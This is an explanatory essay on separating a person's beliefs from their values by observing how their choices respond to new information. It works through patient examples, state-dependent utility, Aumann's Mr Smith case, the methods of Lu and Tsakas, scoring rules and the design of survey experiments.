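# Separating beliefs from values by observing how choices respond to new information

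## Why a choice alone does not show what a person believes or wants

A person's choices depend on what they think is likely and on what they want. Economists, doctors and designers of AI assistants often need to know the two separately, but they can usually observe only the choice, and many different pairs of beliefs and wants lead to the same choice. One way to separate beliefs from wants is to give the person a fact, correct a mistake or change the task, and then record how their choices change. Economists run experiments of this kind, and machine-learning researchers have built related methods for systems that have to work out what people want.

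Here, a *belief* is the probability a person gives to a possible state of the world or to a possible outcome of an action. A *value* is how much the person wants an outcome, written as a number. Economists call this number utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward.

### Two patients who choose alike

Consider a patient who may or may not have an illness and who must decide on treatment before anyone can be sure. Write p for the probability the patient gives to being ill, a for how much better off the treatment leaves the patient if the illness is there, and b for how much worse off it leaves the patient if it is not (side effects, cost, lost weeks). Expected utility theory is the standard model of choice under uncertainty. In it, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the largest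 total. Treatment brings an expected gain of pa and an expected loss of (1 − p)b, so the patient treats when the ratio

R = pa / ((1 − p)b)

exceeds 1. Below 1 the patient declines, and at exactly 1 the patient could go either way.

Patient A thinks illness and health are equally likely (p = 0.5) and cares equally about the gain and the loss (a = b). Patient B thinks illness is fairly unlikely (p = 0.2) but cares four times as much about the gain as about the loss (a = 4b). R is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for A and (0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 1 for B. Both patients decline if the side effects get a tenth worse and accept if they get a tenth milder.

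An adviser still has to tell them apart, because A and B would want different things once they knew the real odds. Suppose good evidence puts the chance of illness at 0.3 and both patients accept that figure. R then falls to about 0.43 for A, who should decline treatment, and rises to about 1.7 for B, who should accept it. An adviser who gives both hesitant patients the same recommendation will be wrong about one of them by that patient's own standards. An adviser who attributes B's interest in treatment to an exaggerated fear of being ill will try to correct a mistake that B has not made.

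### Why utilities can offset any change in beliefs

The two patients are an example of a general problem. In the expected utility calculation, each state of the world contributes its probability times the utility of what happens in it. Choices depend only on these products, not on probability or utility separately.

Tsakas (2023) shows in *Belief identification by proxy* that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same choices. If a person gives probability p(s) to each state s, and outcome x has utility u_s(x) in that state, then an option f that leads to outcome f(s) in state s is worth the sum of p(s) × u_s(f(s)) over all states. We can replace p(s) with any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). When the new probabilities and utilities are multiplied, q(s) cancels, so every option is worth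 the same as before and a person with the new beliefs and utilities would make the same choices.

Applying this operation to patient A gives patient B. A's gain and loss both equal 1, and the belief in illness changes from 0.5 to 0.2. Utilities in the ill state are multiplied by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and those in the healthy state by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so B's gain is 2.5 and B's loss is 0.625, a ratio of four to one. If the same factors apply to everything else A and B care about in the two states, observing a thousand other decisions that depend on this illness would not separate their beliefs from their values, as long as those beliefs did not change.

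Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could assign the same beliefs, such as equal probabilities for all states, to everyone who fits the standard theory, and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities. The observer cannot even be sure which states a person considers possible, because someone who gives a state zero probability behaves the same way as someone who would not care what happened in that state.

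Multiplying all the utilities within a state by a positive number does, however, preserve their order and the person's attitude to risk within that state. Baccelli therefore holds that choices come close to identifying what people desire, in the sense most decision theorists need, but leave their beliefs almost wholly undetermined. This helps the patient's adviser little. The adviser needs to compare a, which belongs to the ill state, with b, which belongs to the healthy one, and the rescaling changes that comparison.

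### Savage, Aumann and the bets of Mr Smith

The rescaled versions are a practical problem because utilities do vary with the state of the world. Money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill than to the same person in good health. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, and those who study insurance routinely assume it.

Because a choice alone does not show what a person believes, the classic method of measuring beliefs by offering people bets runs into trouble. If someone would rather receive $100 if it rains tomorrow than if it is sunny, we naturally infer that they think rain is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its best-known form in 1954. He listed conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a single utility for each outcome.

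Aumann, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), described a case that decision theorists have debated since. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes Mr Smith a surgeon, so that his wife has a reason to want his honest estimate of her chances, and then considers several ways he might respond to her death.

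Suppose Mr Smith gives her survival a probability of one half and would enjoy every dollar half as much without her. A dollar bet on her survival is then worth 1/2 to him, and a dollar bet on her death is worth 1/4. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to him will infer from this two-to-one ratio that he gives her survival a probability of two thirds. If her death would devastate him so much that no sum of money mattered to him, he would pay nothing for a bet on it, and the observer would conclude that he thinks her death impossible. In both cases the observer infers the wrong probability, even though Mr Smith's bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

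Other reactions do show in a person's choices. Suppose widowhood would make Mr Smith cautious, so that x dollars would be worth only the square root of x to him. He is offered a $100 prize on either his wife's death or a long shot, an event with a one-in-ten chance that can happen only if she lives. The long shot is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he takes the long shot. With a $9 prize, the long shot is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death 1.5, so he switches. His choices suggest that he thinks the long shot is more likely than her death when the prize is $100, but less likely when it is $9. This breaks one of Savage's conditions, and an alert observer would notice the inconsistency.

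According to Baccelli, Savage replied that the example misdescribes the outcomes. Mr Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just "$50". Once the outcomes include his wife's fate, their utility need not depend on anything further. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires people to rank options that deliver any outcome in any state, so Mr Smith would have to consider an option that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even where the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even in insurance, where nobody doubts that it exists. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious but, as Tsakas quotes him, was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

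### What the usual assumption leaves out

Most researchers have worked around this problem by assuming that utility is the same in every state. If a person meets Savage's conditions, one description of them always satisfies this assumption, and the probabilities in that description count as the person's beliefs. But the person's choices fit the other descriptions equally well. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist Edi Karni, who regards the assumption as a convention with no consequences for choice. No pattern of bets could therefore be evidence for or against it.

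An example with two currencies, which Baccelli adapts from earlier work, shows this arbitrariness. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if some event happens and half a euro if it does not. A person is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it does not. An analyst who assumes that the dollar has constant worth concludes that the person gives the event a probability of one half, while an analyst who assumes that the euro does concludes that the probability is one third, because a dollar is then worth twice as much if the event happens. The person's belief therefore appears to depend on which currency the analyst treats as constant, even though the bets are the same.

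Inferring a belief from a choice alone can produce a large error in ordinary cases. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must believe the chance that he stays paralysed is 10 percent. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference means she believes the chance is 25 percent.

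The conventional description predicts choices among bets as well as any other, so some theorists reply that none of this matters. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, agrees about the predictions but answers that people often want to know beliefs for some other purpose. An investor who consults a property expert wants to know how the expert thinks prices will change, not whether the expert will buy a house. Tsakas is right, and the same applies to the patient's adviser, who needs to find out whether the patient has made a mistake. A description that fits the patient's choices equally well with or without the mistake does not help the adviser do that.

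On Baccelli's account, bets reveal beliefs when the observer has an independent way to learn the utility in each state. Karni and his fellow economist David Schmeidler proved a theorem that shows one way to do this. The observer asks Mr Smith to rank lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the probabilities written into each lottery so that his own beliefs play no part. His answers give his utilities across the two states. If they agree with his ordinary bets about what is better within each state, the observer can take the products of probability and utility from those bets and divide them by the utilities to find his probabilities. For the husband who would enjoy money half as much, dividing the products 1/2 and 1/4 by the utilities 1 and 1/2 gives his believed probability of one half for each state. The method cannot recover the devastated husband's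 probabilities, but it can show that indifference, not certainty, explains his bets.

The weakness is that nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between a world in which his wife has lived and one in which she has died, so he only tells the observer his rankings and never has to act on them. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some way like this, but later narrowed the claim.

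Tsakas still tries to infer beliefs from choices, but changes what the person bets on. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50 percent chance of getting a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once his health is settled she has no reason to care which pill he took. The observer therefore asks her to bet on the pill, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he does not. Suppose her bets show that she puts the chance of the placebo at 25 percent if he recovers and 56.25 percent if he does not. These average to the known 50 percent only if she gives recovery a 20 percent chance overall, and Bayes' rule then puts her belief in recovery without the drug at 10 percent. The method still needs an assumption about her utilities, namely that the drug has no side effects or anything else she would mind. Tsakas argues that the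 observer can choose an extra event, here which pill he took, for which this assumption is easy to defend.

### What intervening adds to watching

Machine-learning researchers face the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. This requires some account of what the person expected their actions to lead to, and the simplest versions assume that those expectations were correct. Suppose the true chance of illness is 0.2 and such an algorithm is applied to patient A's decisions. A hesitates because A thinks the chance is 0.5. The algorithm fits the same hesitation to a chance of 0.2, so it returns a gain worth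 four times the loss, which describes patient B.

More data of the same sort would not correct this, so the active strategy tries to get a different sort by changing p while a and b stay fixed. The usual model of how information changes p is *Bayesian updating*. A person begins with a prior belief, receives a signal (a piece of evidence, such as a test result, whose probability depends on the true state) and ends with a posterior belief. The odds of illness after the signal equal the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the signal's probability among the ill divided by its probability among the healthy. Patient B starts at odds of one to four, so a test result four times as common among the ill as among the healthy would bring B to even odds.

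Karni and Schmeidler built a theory on this idea in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. They derive both probability and utility from how a person's preferences adjust to new information about which state is likely, without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another. Tsakas describes a more recent method by the economist Jay Lu, in which the analyst supplies different information and observes how often people choose each option in each case. Tsakas calls the method very promising but warns that it might require a large dataset.

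Someone who only watches the patient choose learns R, which combines the patient's belief and values. An adviser who has given the patient a credible figure for the chance of illness, and has reason to think the patient now believes it, knows p. The patient's next decision then depends on one unknown, the ratio of a to b. For example, if p is 0.3, a patient who accepts treatment must care at least 2.3 times as much about the gain as about the loss. This inference holds only if the patient does believe the figure and the conversation has not changed a or b.

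## Deciding what information could separate beliefs from values

Even good evidence about the illness, such as a test result, will not help an adviser tell patient A from patient B if both update by Bayes' rule. The two patients hold different beliefs about the illness, but they will make the same choice after every result, so the adviser has to look for another kind of information.

### Why a test result moves both patients alike

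Suppose a test comes back positive for 80 percent of people with the illness and 20 percent of people without it. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

After a positive result, A's belief in illness rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A cares equally about the gain and the loss, so R = 0.8/0.2 = 4. B's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and B cares four times as much about the gain, so R = (0.5 × 4)/0.5 = 4. After a negative result, A's belief falls to 0.2 and B's to about 0.06, and R is 0.25 for both. Both patients accept treatment after a positive result and decline it after a negative one. They would also tolerate the same worsening of the side effects before changing their minds.

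This happens because R is the odds of illness, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a/b. A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio and does not change a/b, so it multiplies R by the same number whatever p was. Two people who start with the same R will therefore still have the same R however many test results they both see.

The argument holds for any number of states and options. Write L(s) for the probability of the observed signal in state s, and P for the overall probability that the person gave to seeing that signal. By Bayes' rule, the person's new probability for s is p(s)L(s)/P. An option f that leads to outcome f(s) in state s is now worth the sum, over all states, of

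p(s) × L(s) × u_s(f(s)) / P.

The earlier rescaling from p(s) to q(s) still works, because q(s) cancels and p(s) × L(s) × u_s(f(s)) stays the same in every state. The rescaling changes P, but every option's worth is divided by the same P, so the options keep their order. A signal multiplies the product of probability and utility in each state by L(s), which does not depend on how that product is split between the two.

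Even a perfect test would not help, because it would make both patients certain whether they were ill. A patient who is certain of being ill no longer has to weigh a against b, so after a positive result both would accept any treatment that did them some good.

The change in R measures how reliable the patient takes the test to be. If R rises only from 1 to 2 after a positive result, either the patient has treated the test as weaker than it is, or being tested has changed what the patient wants. An adviser can learn from this how well someone handles evidence, but not what that person believed before the test.

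All of this assumes that the patient maximises expected utility. Some people may instead give extra weight to whichever state would be worst for them. Multiplying the utilities in one state can then change which state is worst, and so change their choices. Mononen proves that choices fully identify both utilities and probabilities in general models of choice under ambiguity, where people do not settle on a single set of probabilities. Baccelli argues that theories outside expected utility are less exposed to the problem, although Tsakas notes that it persists in some of them. The adviser can rely little on these results, because the method would still fail for patients who choose as the standard theory recommends.

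### Stating the probability

A different kind of information, *belief-setting information*, replaces the patient's belief. Suppose the adviser can say credibly that half of people with this patient's history and symptoms have the illness, and the patient adopts that figure. A already believed it, so A's R stays at 1. B's belief moves from 0.2 to 0.5, so B's R becomes (0.5 × 4)/0.5 = 4.

The adviser now knows p and can solve for the values. If p* is the stated probability and R* is the value of R after the patient hears it, then

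a/b = R* × (1 − p*)/p*.

With p* at 0.5, this gives an a/b of 1 for A and 4 for B. The adviser can then work out what each patient believed before the statement, when R was 1 for both. Dividing R by a/b gives original odds of illness of 1 for A and 1/4 for B, so their original beliefs were 0.5 and 0.2.

The statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 for A and 4 for B because it brings them to the same belief from different starting points. A test result has the same likelihood ratio for everyone, so patients who started with different beliefs still disagree after seeing it. A stated probability removes that disagreement, so any remaining difference in their choices must come from their values.

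The method fails if patients treat the adviser's figure as one more piece of evidence. Suppose both hear "half" and think an adviser would be twice as likely to say this to someone who was ill. R then doubles to 2 for each of them. The adviser, who assumes that both now believe 0.5, concludes that both care twice as much about the gain as about the loss, which is true of neither. Economists who use the method therefore usually ask people for their beliefs again after informing them.

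A single yes or no shows only whether R is above or below 1. If the stated chance of illness is 0.5, A is indifferent and B accepts. At 0.9, R is 9 for A and 36 for B, so both accept, and at 0.1 both decline. A accepts treatment when the chance exceeds 0.5, and B when it exceeds 0.2, so a yes or no distinguishes them only if the stated chance is between those two values. Outside that range, the adviser has to measure R by varying the treatment. Suppose all the harm comes from a side effect that affects 10 percent of healthy people who take the drug. A patient with R = 4 would accept versions of the drug that harm up to 40 percent of them.

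An honest adviser can offer only true figures, which may not include the most revealing one. Hypothetical lotteries like Karni and Schmeidler's avoid this limit, but Tsakas objects that hypothetical choices make such methods cumbersome. A true and credible figure lets the adviser observe a real decision, but the adviser has only as many figures to offer as the evidence supports.

### Asking for the belief

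The adviser could also measure the patient's belief instead of changing it. If B's choices show that R is 1 and B reports a 0.2 chance of being ill, then a/b = (1 × 0.8)/0.2 = 4, and the adviser needs no new information. Tsakas gives the example of a 2008 study by Delavande, which combined the probabilities women gave for becoming pregnant with their choices among birth control methods. Together, these data identify how much the women wanted or feared a pregnancy, so researchers can predict how the women would respond to a change in policy.

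Reported beliefs can help separate beliefs from values only if the reports are accurate. Economists often pay people for accurate reports. The most popular scheme, the *quadratic scoring rule*, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. People who care only about expected money do best under this rule by reporting honestly. But Tsakas shows that the rule does not reward honesty when money is worth more to someone in one state of the world than in another.

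Suppose the woman whose husband is paralysed thinks that he has a 10 percent chance of recovery and that a dollar would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. She does best to report a higher chance than she believes, because she then loses less if he recovers, when money matters more to her. Tsakas's formula multiplies her true odds of 1 to 9 by three, so she reports odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance.

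An observer could not detect this, because her bets imply the same odds of 1 to 3. Her report and her bets both fit a woman who expects recovery with a probability of 25 percent and values money equally in both states. According to Tsakas, almost all the standard payment schemes have this flaw, because choosing a report under any of them amounts to choosing from a menu of bets. One older remedy is to make the payments large enough to outweigh the person's other stakes in the outcome. Tsakas points out that this requires either an enormous budget or imaginary money.

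Asking people what they believe without paying them avoids the distortion but gives them no reward for answering carefully. It also departs from what Baccelli describes as the official doctrine of economics, under which economists infer beliefs from behaviour and do not accept verbal reports as evidence. That doctrine matters less to an adviser who wants to help a patient than to a theorist who wants to define belief. The adviser's practical worry is bias, because the people whose beliefs matter most often have a stake in the answer.

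### Counting how often signals arrive

The effect of a test result on R does not distinguish A from B, but the two patients expect positive results at different rates. Someone who assigns illness a probability p expects a positive result with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 50 percent for A and 32 percent for B.

One patient who takes one test cannot show this difference, so suppose two doctors each decide for hundreds of patients. Half the patients in Doctor A's clinic have the illness, as do a fifth of those in Doctor B's. Each doctor knows the rate in their own clinic and has the same values as the patient with the same letter. Both are undecided about an untested patient, and both treat after a positive result and decline to treat after a negative one. Doctor A ends up treating 50 percent of patients and Doctor B 32 percent. An observer who knows how accurate the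 test is, and sees only how often each doctor treats, can set each treatment rate equal to 0.2 + 0.6p and solve for p, which gives 0.5 for Doctor A and 0.2 for Doctor B. The observer can then infer each doctor's values as before.

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, developed a general theory of this kind based on *stochastic choice*, which is how often a decision-maker picks each option when the observer cannot see the information behind each decision. Lu proves that observing these frequencies under two information treatments identifies both beliefs and state-dependent utilities, as long as one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer already knows the signal structure (how probable each signal is in each state).

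One source of information is usually called more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second, a definition due to the statistician David Blackwell. Lu uses a weaker comparison, so the theorem also covers some pairs of treatments that Blackwell's definition cannot rank.

Doctor B's case shows why a second treatment can make up for not knowing the test's accuracy. Let k be the unknown ratio a/b, and let the doctor's choices before any testing serve as the less informative treatment. Before testing, R is 1, so the doctor's belief must be 1/(1 + k). After testing, R is 4 in 32 percent of cases, which gives a belief of 4/(4 + k), and 0.25 in the other 68 percent, which gives a belief of 0.25/(0.25 + k).

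If a Bayesian's expectations are accurate, their beliefs after a test average out to their belief before it. Otherwise they could predict which way the test would shift their belief, and should have shifted it already. Suppose the observer guesses that k is 1. The belief before the test would then be 0.5, but the beliefs after it would average 0.39, so the guess is wrong. If k is 4, the belief before the test and the average after it are both 0.2, and no other positive value of k makes them equal. The observer has now found a/b and p without knowing anything about the test, and can use them to calculate its accuracy.

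A sharper test could replace the untested decisions. Suppose it is positive for 90 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the healthy. In Doctor B's clinic, 26 percent of cases would then have R = 9, and the rest would have R = 1/9. Guessing that k = 1 implies average beliefs of 0.39 under the ordinary test and 0.31 under the sharper one, while guessing that k = 4 implies 0.2 under both.

*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, UC Irvine's abstract of a talk Lu gave on an earlier version of the theory, also starts from choices before the signal and how often each option is chosen after it. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) describes Lu's result the same way.

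In these calculations, the observer knows R after signals that only the doctor sees. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2016) shows that choice frequencies can reveal a person's private information. The working version (Lu, 2015) explains the technique of adding an option with a fixed payoff and lowering its value step by step. Suppose Doctor A, who cares only about expected money here, can take either a fixed payment or a bet that pays $100 if the next patient is ill. The bet is worth $80 to the doctor after a positive result and $20 after a negative one. The doctor never takes the bet when the fixed payment is $90, takes it half the time at $50, and always takes it at $10. The share of bets taken jumps as the fixed payment falls past $80 and again past $20, so the observer learns that the doctor holds beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 equally often.

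Better information spreads the jumps further apart. With the sharper test they would be at $90 and $10, so an observer can tell which of two people is better informed by comparing how widely their choices vary. The 2016 theory assumes that utility is the same in every state. If money were worth more to the doctor when a patient was ill, an observer could learn only the combination of belief and value from the jumps. The 2019 theorem deals with separating the two.

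### When the person's expectations are wrong

The UC Irvine abstract assumes that the person is Bayesian and that signals affect beliefs but not tastes. In Lu's method, as Tsakas explains it, the observer uses the observed frequency of choices to get the overall probability of each signal, then finds the prior belief consistent with it. This also requires the person to expect signals about as often as they really arrive. A person with stable tastes who applies Bayes' rule correctly could still expect the wrong frequencies if their starting belief is mistaken.

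If Doctor B moves to the clinic where half the patients are ill but still believes that only a fifth are, positive results arrive 50 percent of the time. R is still 1 before testing, 4 after a positive and 0.25 after a negative. Doctor A produces the same data, so the observer concludes that Doctor B believes half the patients are ill and weighs gain and loss equally. The observer has mistaken the clinic's true rate of illness for the doctor's belief and adjusted the doctor's values to fit. This is the rescaling from the start of the problem, with the true rate as the alternative belief.

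More tests would not expose the error, and neither would records of who was really ill. Lu (2015) proposes a test of whether beliefs match reality, using joint data on choices and actual states, and *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* describes how an analyst with such data can identify incorrect beliefs. But both assume that utility does not vary with the state. Without that assumption, Doctor B passes the test despite being mistaken, because 80 percent of the patients this doctor treats after a positive result turn out to be ill, just as with Doctor A.

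This limits what the method can show about discrimination, the application that Lu's department emphasises. UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a hiring manager who rejects minority applicants. The manager may dislike working with members of the group (*taste-based discrimination*) or may use group membership to guess at an applicant's ability (*statistical discrimination*). If the employer introduces a job test, hiring should follow the applicants' true ability more closely. Other things being equal, their true ability would be lower if the discrimination was statistical, so the change in hiring can help show which kind it was. UCLA suggests similar comparisons for loan approvals before and after automated credit scoring, and for the recommendations of doctors who may favour a drug because its manufacturer pays them, before and after better diagnostic technology.

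The comparison of true ability depends on the manager's stereotype being accurate. Suppose half the applicants are qualified, but the manager believes only a fifth are and gives equal weight to gaining a good hire and avoiding a bad one. Before any test, R is 0.25. An observer who assumes the manager knows the true rate will attribute the 0.25 entirely to values and conclude that the manager minds a bad hire from this group four times as much as they welcome a good one. The manager will look prejudiced, even though correct figures would end the unequal treatment. The method is therefore safer for decision-makers who get regular feedback, such as a lender with years of repayment records, than for people whose beliefs nobody has checked.

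The method also cannot handle one-time events, such as the paralysed man's recovery or the next presidential election, because, as Tsakas points out, nobody can collect choice frequencies about them.

### Betting on something the person does not care about

Tsakas's own method works for single events. He calls the added event a *proxy*. In the drug trial, the proxy is which pill the husband took, but it could also be something other than a treatment, such as a gene.

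Suppose half of all people carry a certain gene. Patients A and B know this, and both think the gene is more common among people with the illness. The gene has no other effects, and neither patient knows whether they carry it. The adviser offers each patient a bet on having the gene that counts only if they turn out to be ill, and another that counts only if they turn out to be healthy. The patient can win or lose the first bet only when ill, so any effect of illness on the value of money applies equally to winning and losing and cancels out. The usual payment schemes therefore reward an honest answer.

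Write g for the patient's probability of having the gene if ill, and h for the same probability if healthy. These have to average to the known 50 percent, weighted by the patient's belief in illness:

0.5 = pg + (1 − p)h, so p = (0.5 − h)/(g − h).

If A's bets show g = 0.8 and h = 0.2, then p = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If B's show g = 0.8 and h = 0.425, then p = 0.075/0.375 = 0.2. The adviser has learned what both patients believe about the illness without asking either to bet on it.

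Tsakas sets four conditions for a proxy. First, once patients know whether they are ill, they must not care whether they have the gene. Second, some information about the proxy must leave the belief of interest unchanged. In the drug trial, this is learning that the man got the placebo. In the gene example, the patient learns nothing, so the condition holds automatically. Third, the patient must accept the stated overall probability of 50 percent. Fourth, the patient must think that the gene and the illness are related, because if g and h were equal, both would be 0.5 and every value of p would fit.

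An observer can tell from the choices whether g and h differ, provided that the patient has no stake in the gene. The choices cannot confirm the other three conditions, so the observer has to defend them by common sense. Tsakas compares this to the use of *instrumental variables* in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about a variable chosen for the purpose. An observer who worries that the placebo effect might alter the husband's chances can use the gene instead. In another of Tsakas's examples, the wife hears that a doctor has predicted recovery, and she bets on whether the doctor is an expert or a charlatan, which are equally likely.

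The estimate of B's belief is more sensitive to errors in h when the link between the proxy and the state is weak. With g = 0.8 and h = 0.425, an error that lowers h by two percentage points, to 0.405, moves the estimate from 20 to 24 percent. If B saw only a slight connection, with g = 0.55 and h = 0.4875, the same error would move it from 20 to 39 percent.

The method also requires the person's beliefs to be consistent. Suppose B has read that 80 percent of ill people and 20 percent of healthy people carry the gene, and bets accordingly, but still feels that the chance of illness is 0.2. Together, these beliefs imply that 32 percent of people carry the gene, but B knows that half do. The formula would return p = 0.5, the probability B should infer from the published figures, rather than the 0.2 B believes. A proxy is probably safer if the person knows no published statistics about it, though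 they would then have less information to judge it by.

Tsakas describes his approach as Lu's turned upside down. Lu's observer takes the overall probability of each signal from the data, and either knows the signal's probability in each state or infers it from two treatments. Tsakas's observer asks the person for the probability of the proxy in each state and takes its overall probability from a public fact. With two states, this requires only two answers from one person. The person can also be wrong about the illness, because only the overall probability of the gene has to be accurate, and the observer can announce it. The announcement also sets a belief, but about something the person has less reason to dispute.

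Tsakas proves that once an observer has identified a person's actual belief, ordinary choices are enough to identify that person's state-dependent utility. For B, a belief of 0.2 and an R of 1 again give a ratio of four to one.

The table compares the routes for someone who maximises expected utility. All of them also require the person's values to stay the same while the observer gathers the data.

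| Route | What the observer needs | What else has to be true | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | R before and after a result | The person updates by Bayes' rule | How strong the person takes the evidence to be, but neither p nor a/b |
| Stated probability | R before and after a credible figure between 0 and 1 | The person adopts the figure | a/b, and then the original p |
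| Measured belief | R and a report of p | The person's stake in the outcome does not distort the report | a/b |
| Frequency of signals (Lu) | Many comparable choices, plus either the test's accuracy or a second treatment that is more or less informative | The person updates by Bayes' rule and expects signals as often as they arrive | p and a/b |
| Proxy (Tsakas) | Bets on a related event in each state, the event's overall probability, and R | The person has no separate stake in the event, accepts its overall probability and holds consistent beliefs | p, even if it is mistaken, and then a/b |

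## Measuring beliefs and designing the information treatment

Economists test whether people have come to believe a figure they were given by surveying hundreds or thousands of people. They ask each person for a belief, give some of them information, ask again and observe a choice. They assign the information at random, so any systematic difference between the groups afterwards comes from the information. *Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations* (Fuster and Zafar, 2022) describes this as the most common kind of experiment on the subject.

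*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2023) compares the options at each step. An earlier experiment by Roth and Wohlfart, reported in *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2020), shows most of these steps in practice. They gave Americans one of two genuine professional forecasts of the risk of a recession. According to the 2018 working paper, they surveyed 1,124 full-time workers in the summer of 2017, and told 569 of them that a forecaster put the risk at 35 percent and the other 555 that a forecaster put it at 5 percent.

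### Asking what people believe at the start

Researchers ask for people's prior beliefs because the same fact can shift those beliefs in opposite directions. Cruces and colleagues told people where they stood in the income distribution. Those who had overestimated their rank should revise it downwards and those who had underestimated it upwards, so the average belief might hardly change even if everyone learned something. A researcher who knows the priors can analyse the two groups separately.

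The simplest question offers a verbal scale, such as "very low" to "very high". People find it easy to answer, but they mean different things by the same words. Suppose a survey asks whether the immigrant share of the US population is high and then tells people that it is 12 percent. Someone who answered "high" may have had 10 or 30 percent in mind, so the researcher does not know which way that person's belief should move.

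Asking for a single number solves this problem but hides how uncertain the person is. People also differ in which number they report. Someone who thinks inflation will probably be 2 percent but might reach 10 could honestly report the most likely figure, which is 2, or the average of the possibilities, which is higher.

Asking for probabilities gives the researcher the most information, but many people find probabilities hard, and the questions take longer, so more people may give up. People who are unsure how to answer also tend to give answers near 50:50. In the first version of their review, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2020) recommended probability questions mainly for numerate groups and for studies that need a precise measure of uncertainty. In the 2021 version, they instead point out that visual aids have helped even people with low literacy. The case for probabilities is stronger when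 separating beliefs from values than in most surveys, because calculating the patient's ratio R requires a number for p, which an answer like "fairly likely" doesn't provide.

Roth and Wohlfart asked respondents for the probability of a recession, after briefly explaining how to express expectations as percentages. Only 6.5 percent of respondents answered exactly 50, and fewer than 1 percent answered 0 or 100, which suggests that most could use the scale. The question defined a recession as a fall in real GDP between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, so all respondents were judging the same event, and official figures would later provide an objective benchmark. Haaland and colleagues favour questions with such benchmarks because people interpret them more consistently and researchers can measure how wrong the answers are. A survey on inequality, for example, can ask what share of income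 goes to the top 1 percent instead of whether inequality is high.

With a benchmark, researchers can also pay people for accuracy. Payment seems to matter mostly in politics, where some people give the answer that suits their party. Haaland and colleagues report that it narrows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers about the unemployment rate but has little effect on most non-political beliefs. In a separate test, Roth and Wohlfart offered some of 300 online workers up to $1 for an accurate recession forecast, using the quadratic scoring rule. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of workers who weren't offered the bonus.

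Paying for accurate answers can make the measurement worse if people can look them up, because the researcher then records what they found online instead of what they believed. Payment rules can also confuse people. The *binarized scoring rule*, a popular alternative to the quadratic rule, offers a fixed prize and gives people a better chance of winning it the more accurate they are, so honest reporting is the best strategy whatever their attitude to risk. Yet Danz and colleagues found that people reported more truthfully when the researchers did not explain how the rule worked. Haaland and colleagues therefore advise telling people that honest answers are in their interest and showing the mathematics only to those who ask. The binarized rule has the same distortion that Tsakas found in the quadratic rule, so an unpaid question may be better for a patient with a lot at stake.

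Finally, the researcher should ask how sure people are. "Ten percent" may be a firm conviction or a guess, and the reason a person later ignores the evidence may depend on which it was. Some recent studies focus on this uncertainty. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, for example, Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich gave professional forecasts to 1,036 US residents.

### Choosing what to tell people

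Researchers most often use official statistics as the information treatment, because they can compare a number directly with the respondent's prior. When the belief is about the future, no statistic exists yet, so they use expert forecasts. Because experts disagree, researchers can show different respondents different forecasts without lying to anyone.

Information about what other people do is harder to interpret because it can change both beliefs and values. Someone who hears that a friend has bought an investment may conclude that it is a good one, and may also want it because the friend has it. Bursztyn and colleagues called these effects social learning and social utility, and used information treatments to separate them in financial decisions. A researcher who wants values to stay fixed should avoid this kind of information unless the experiment can tell the two effects apart.

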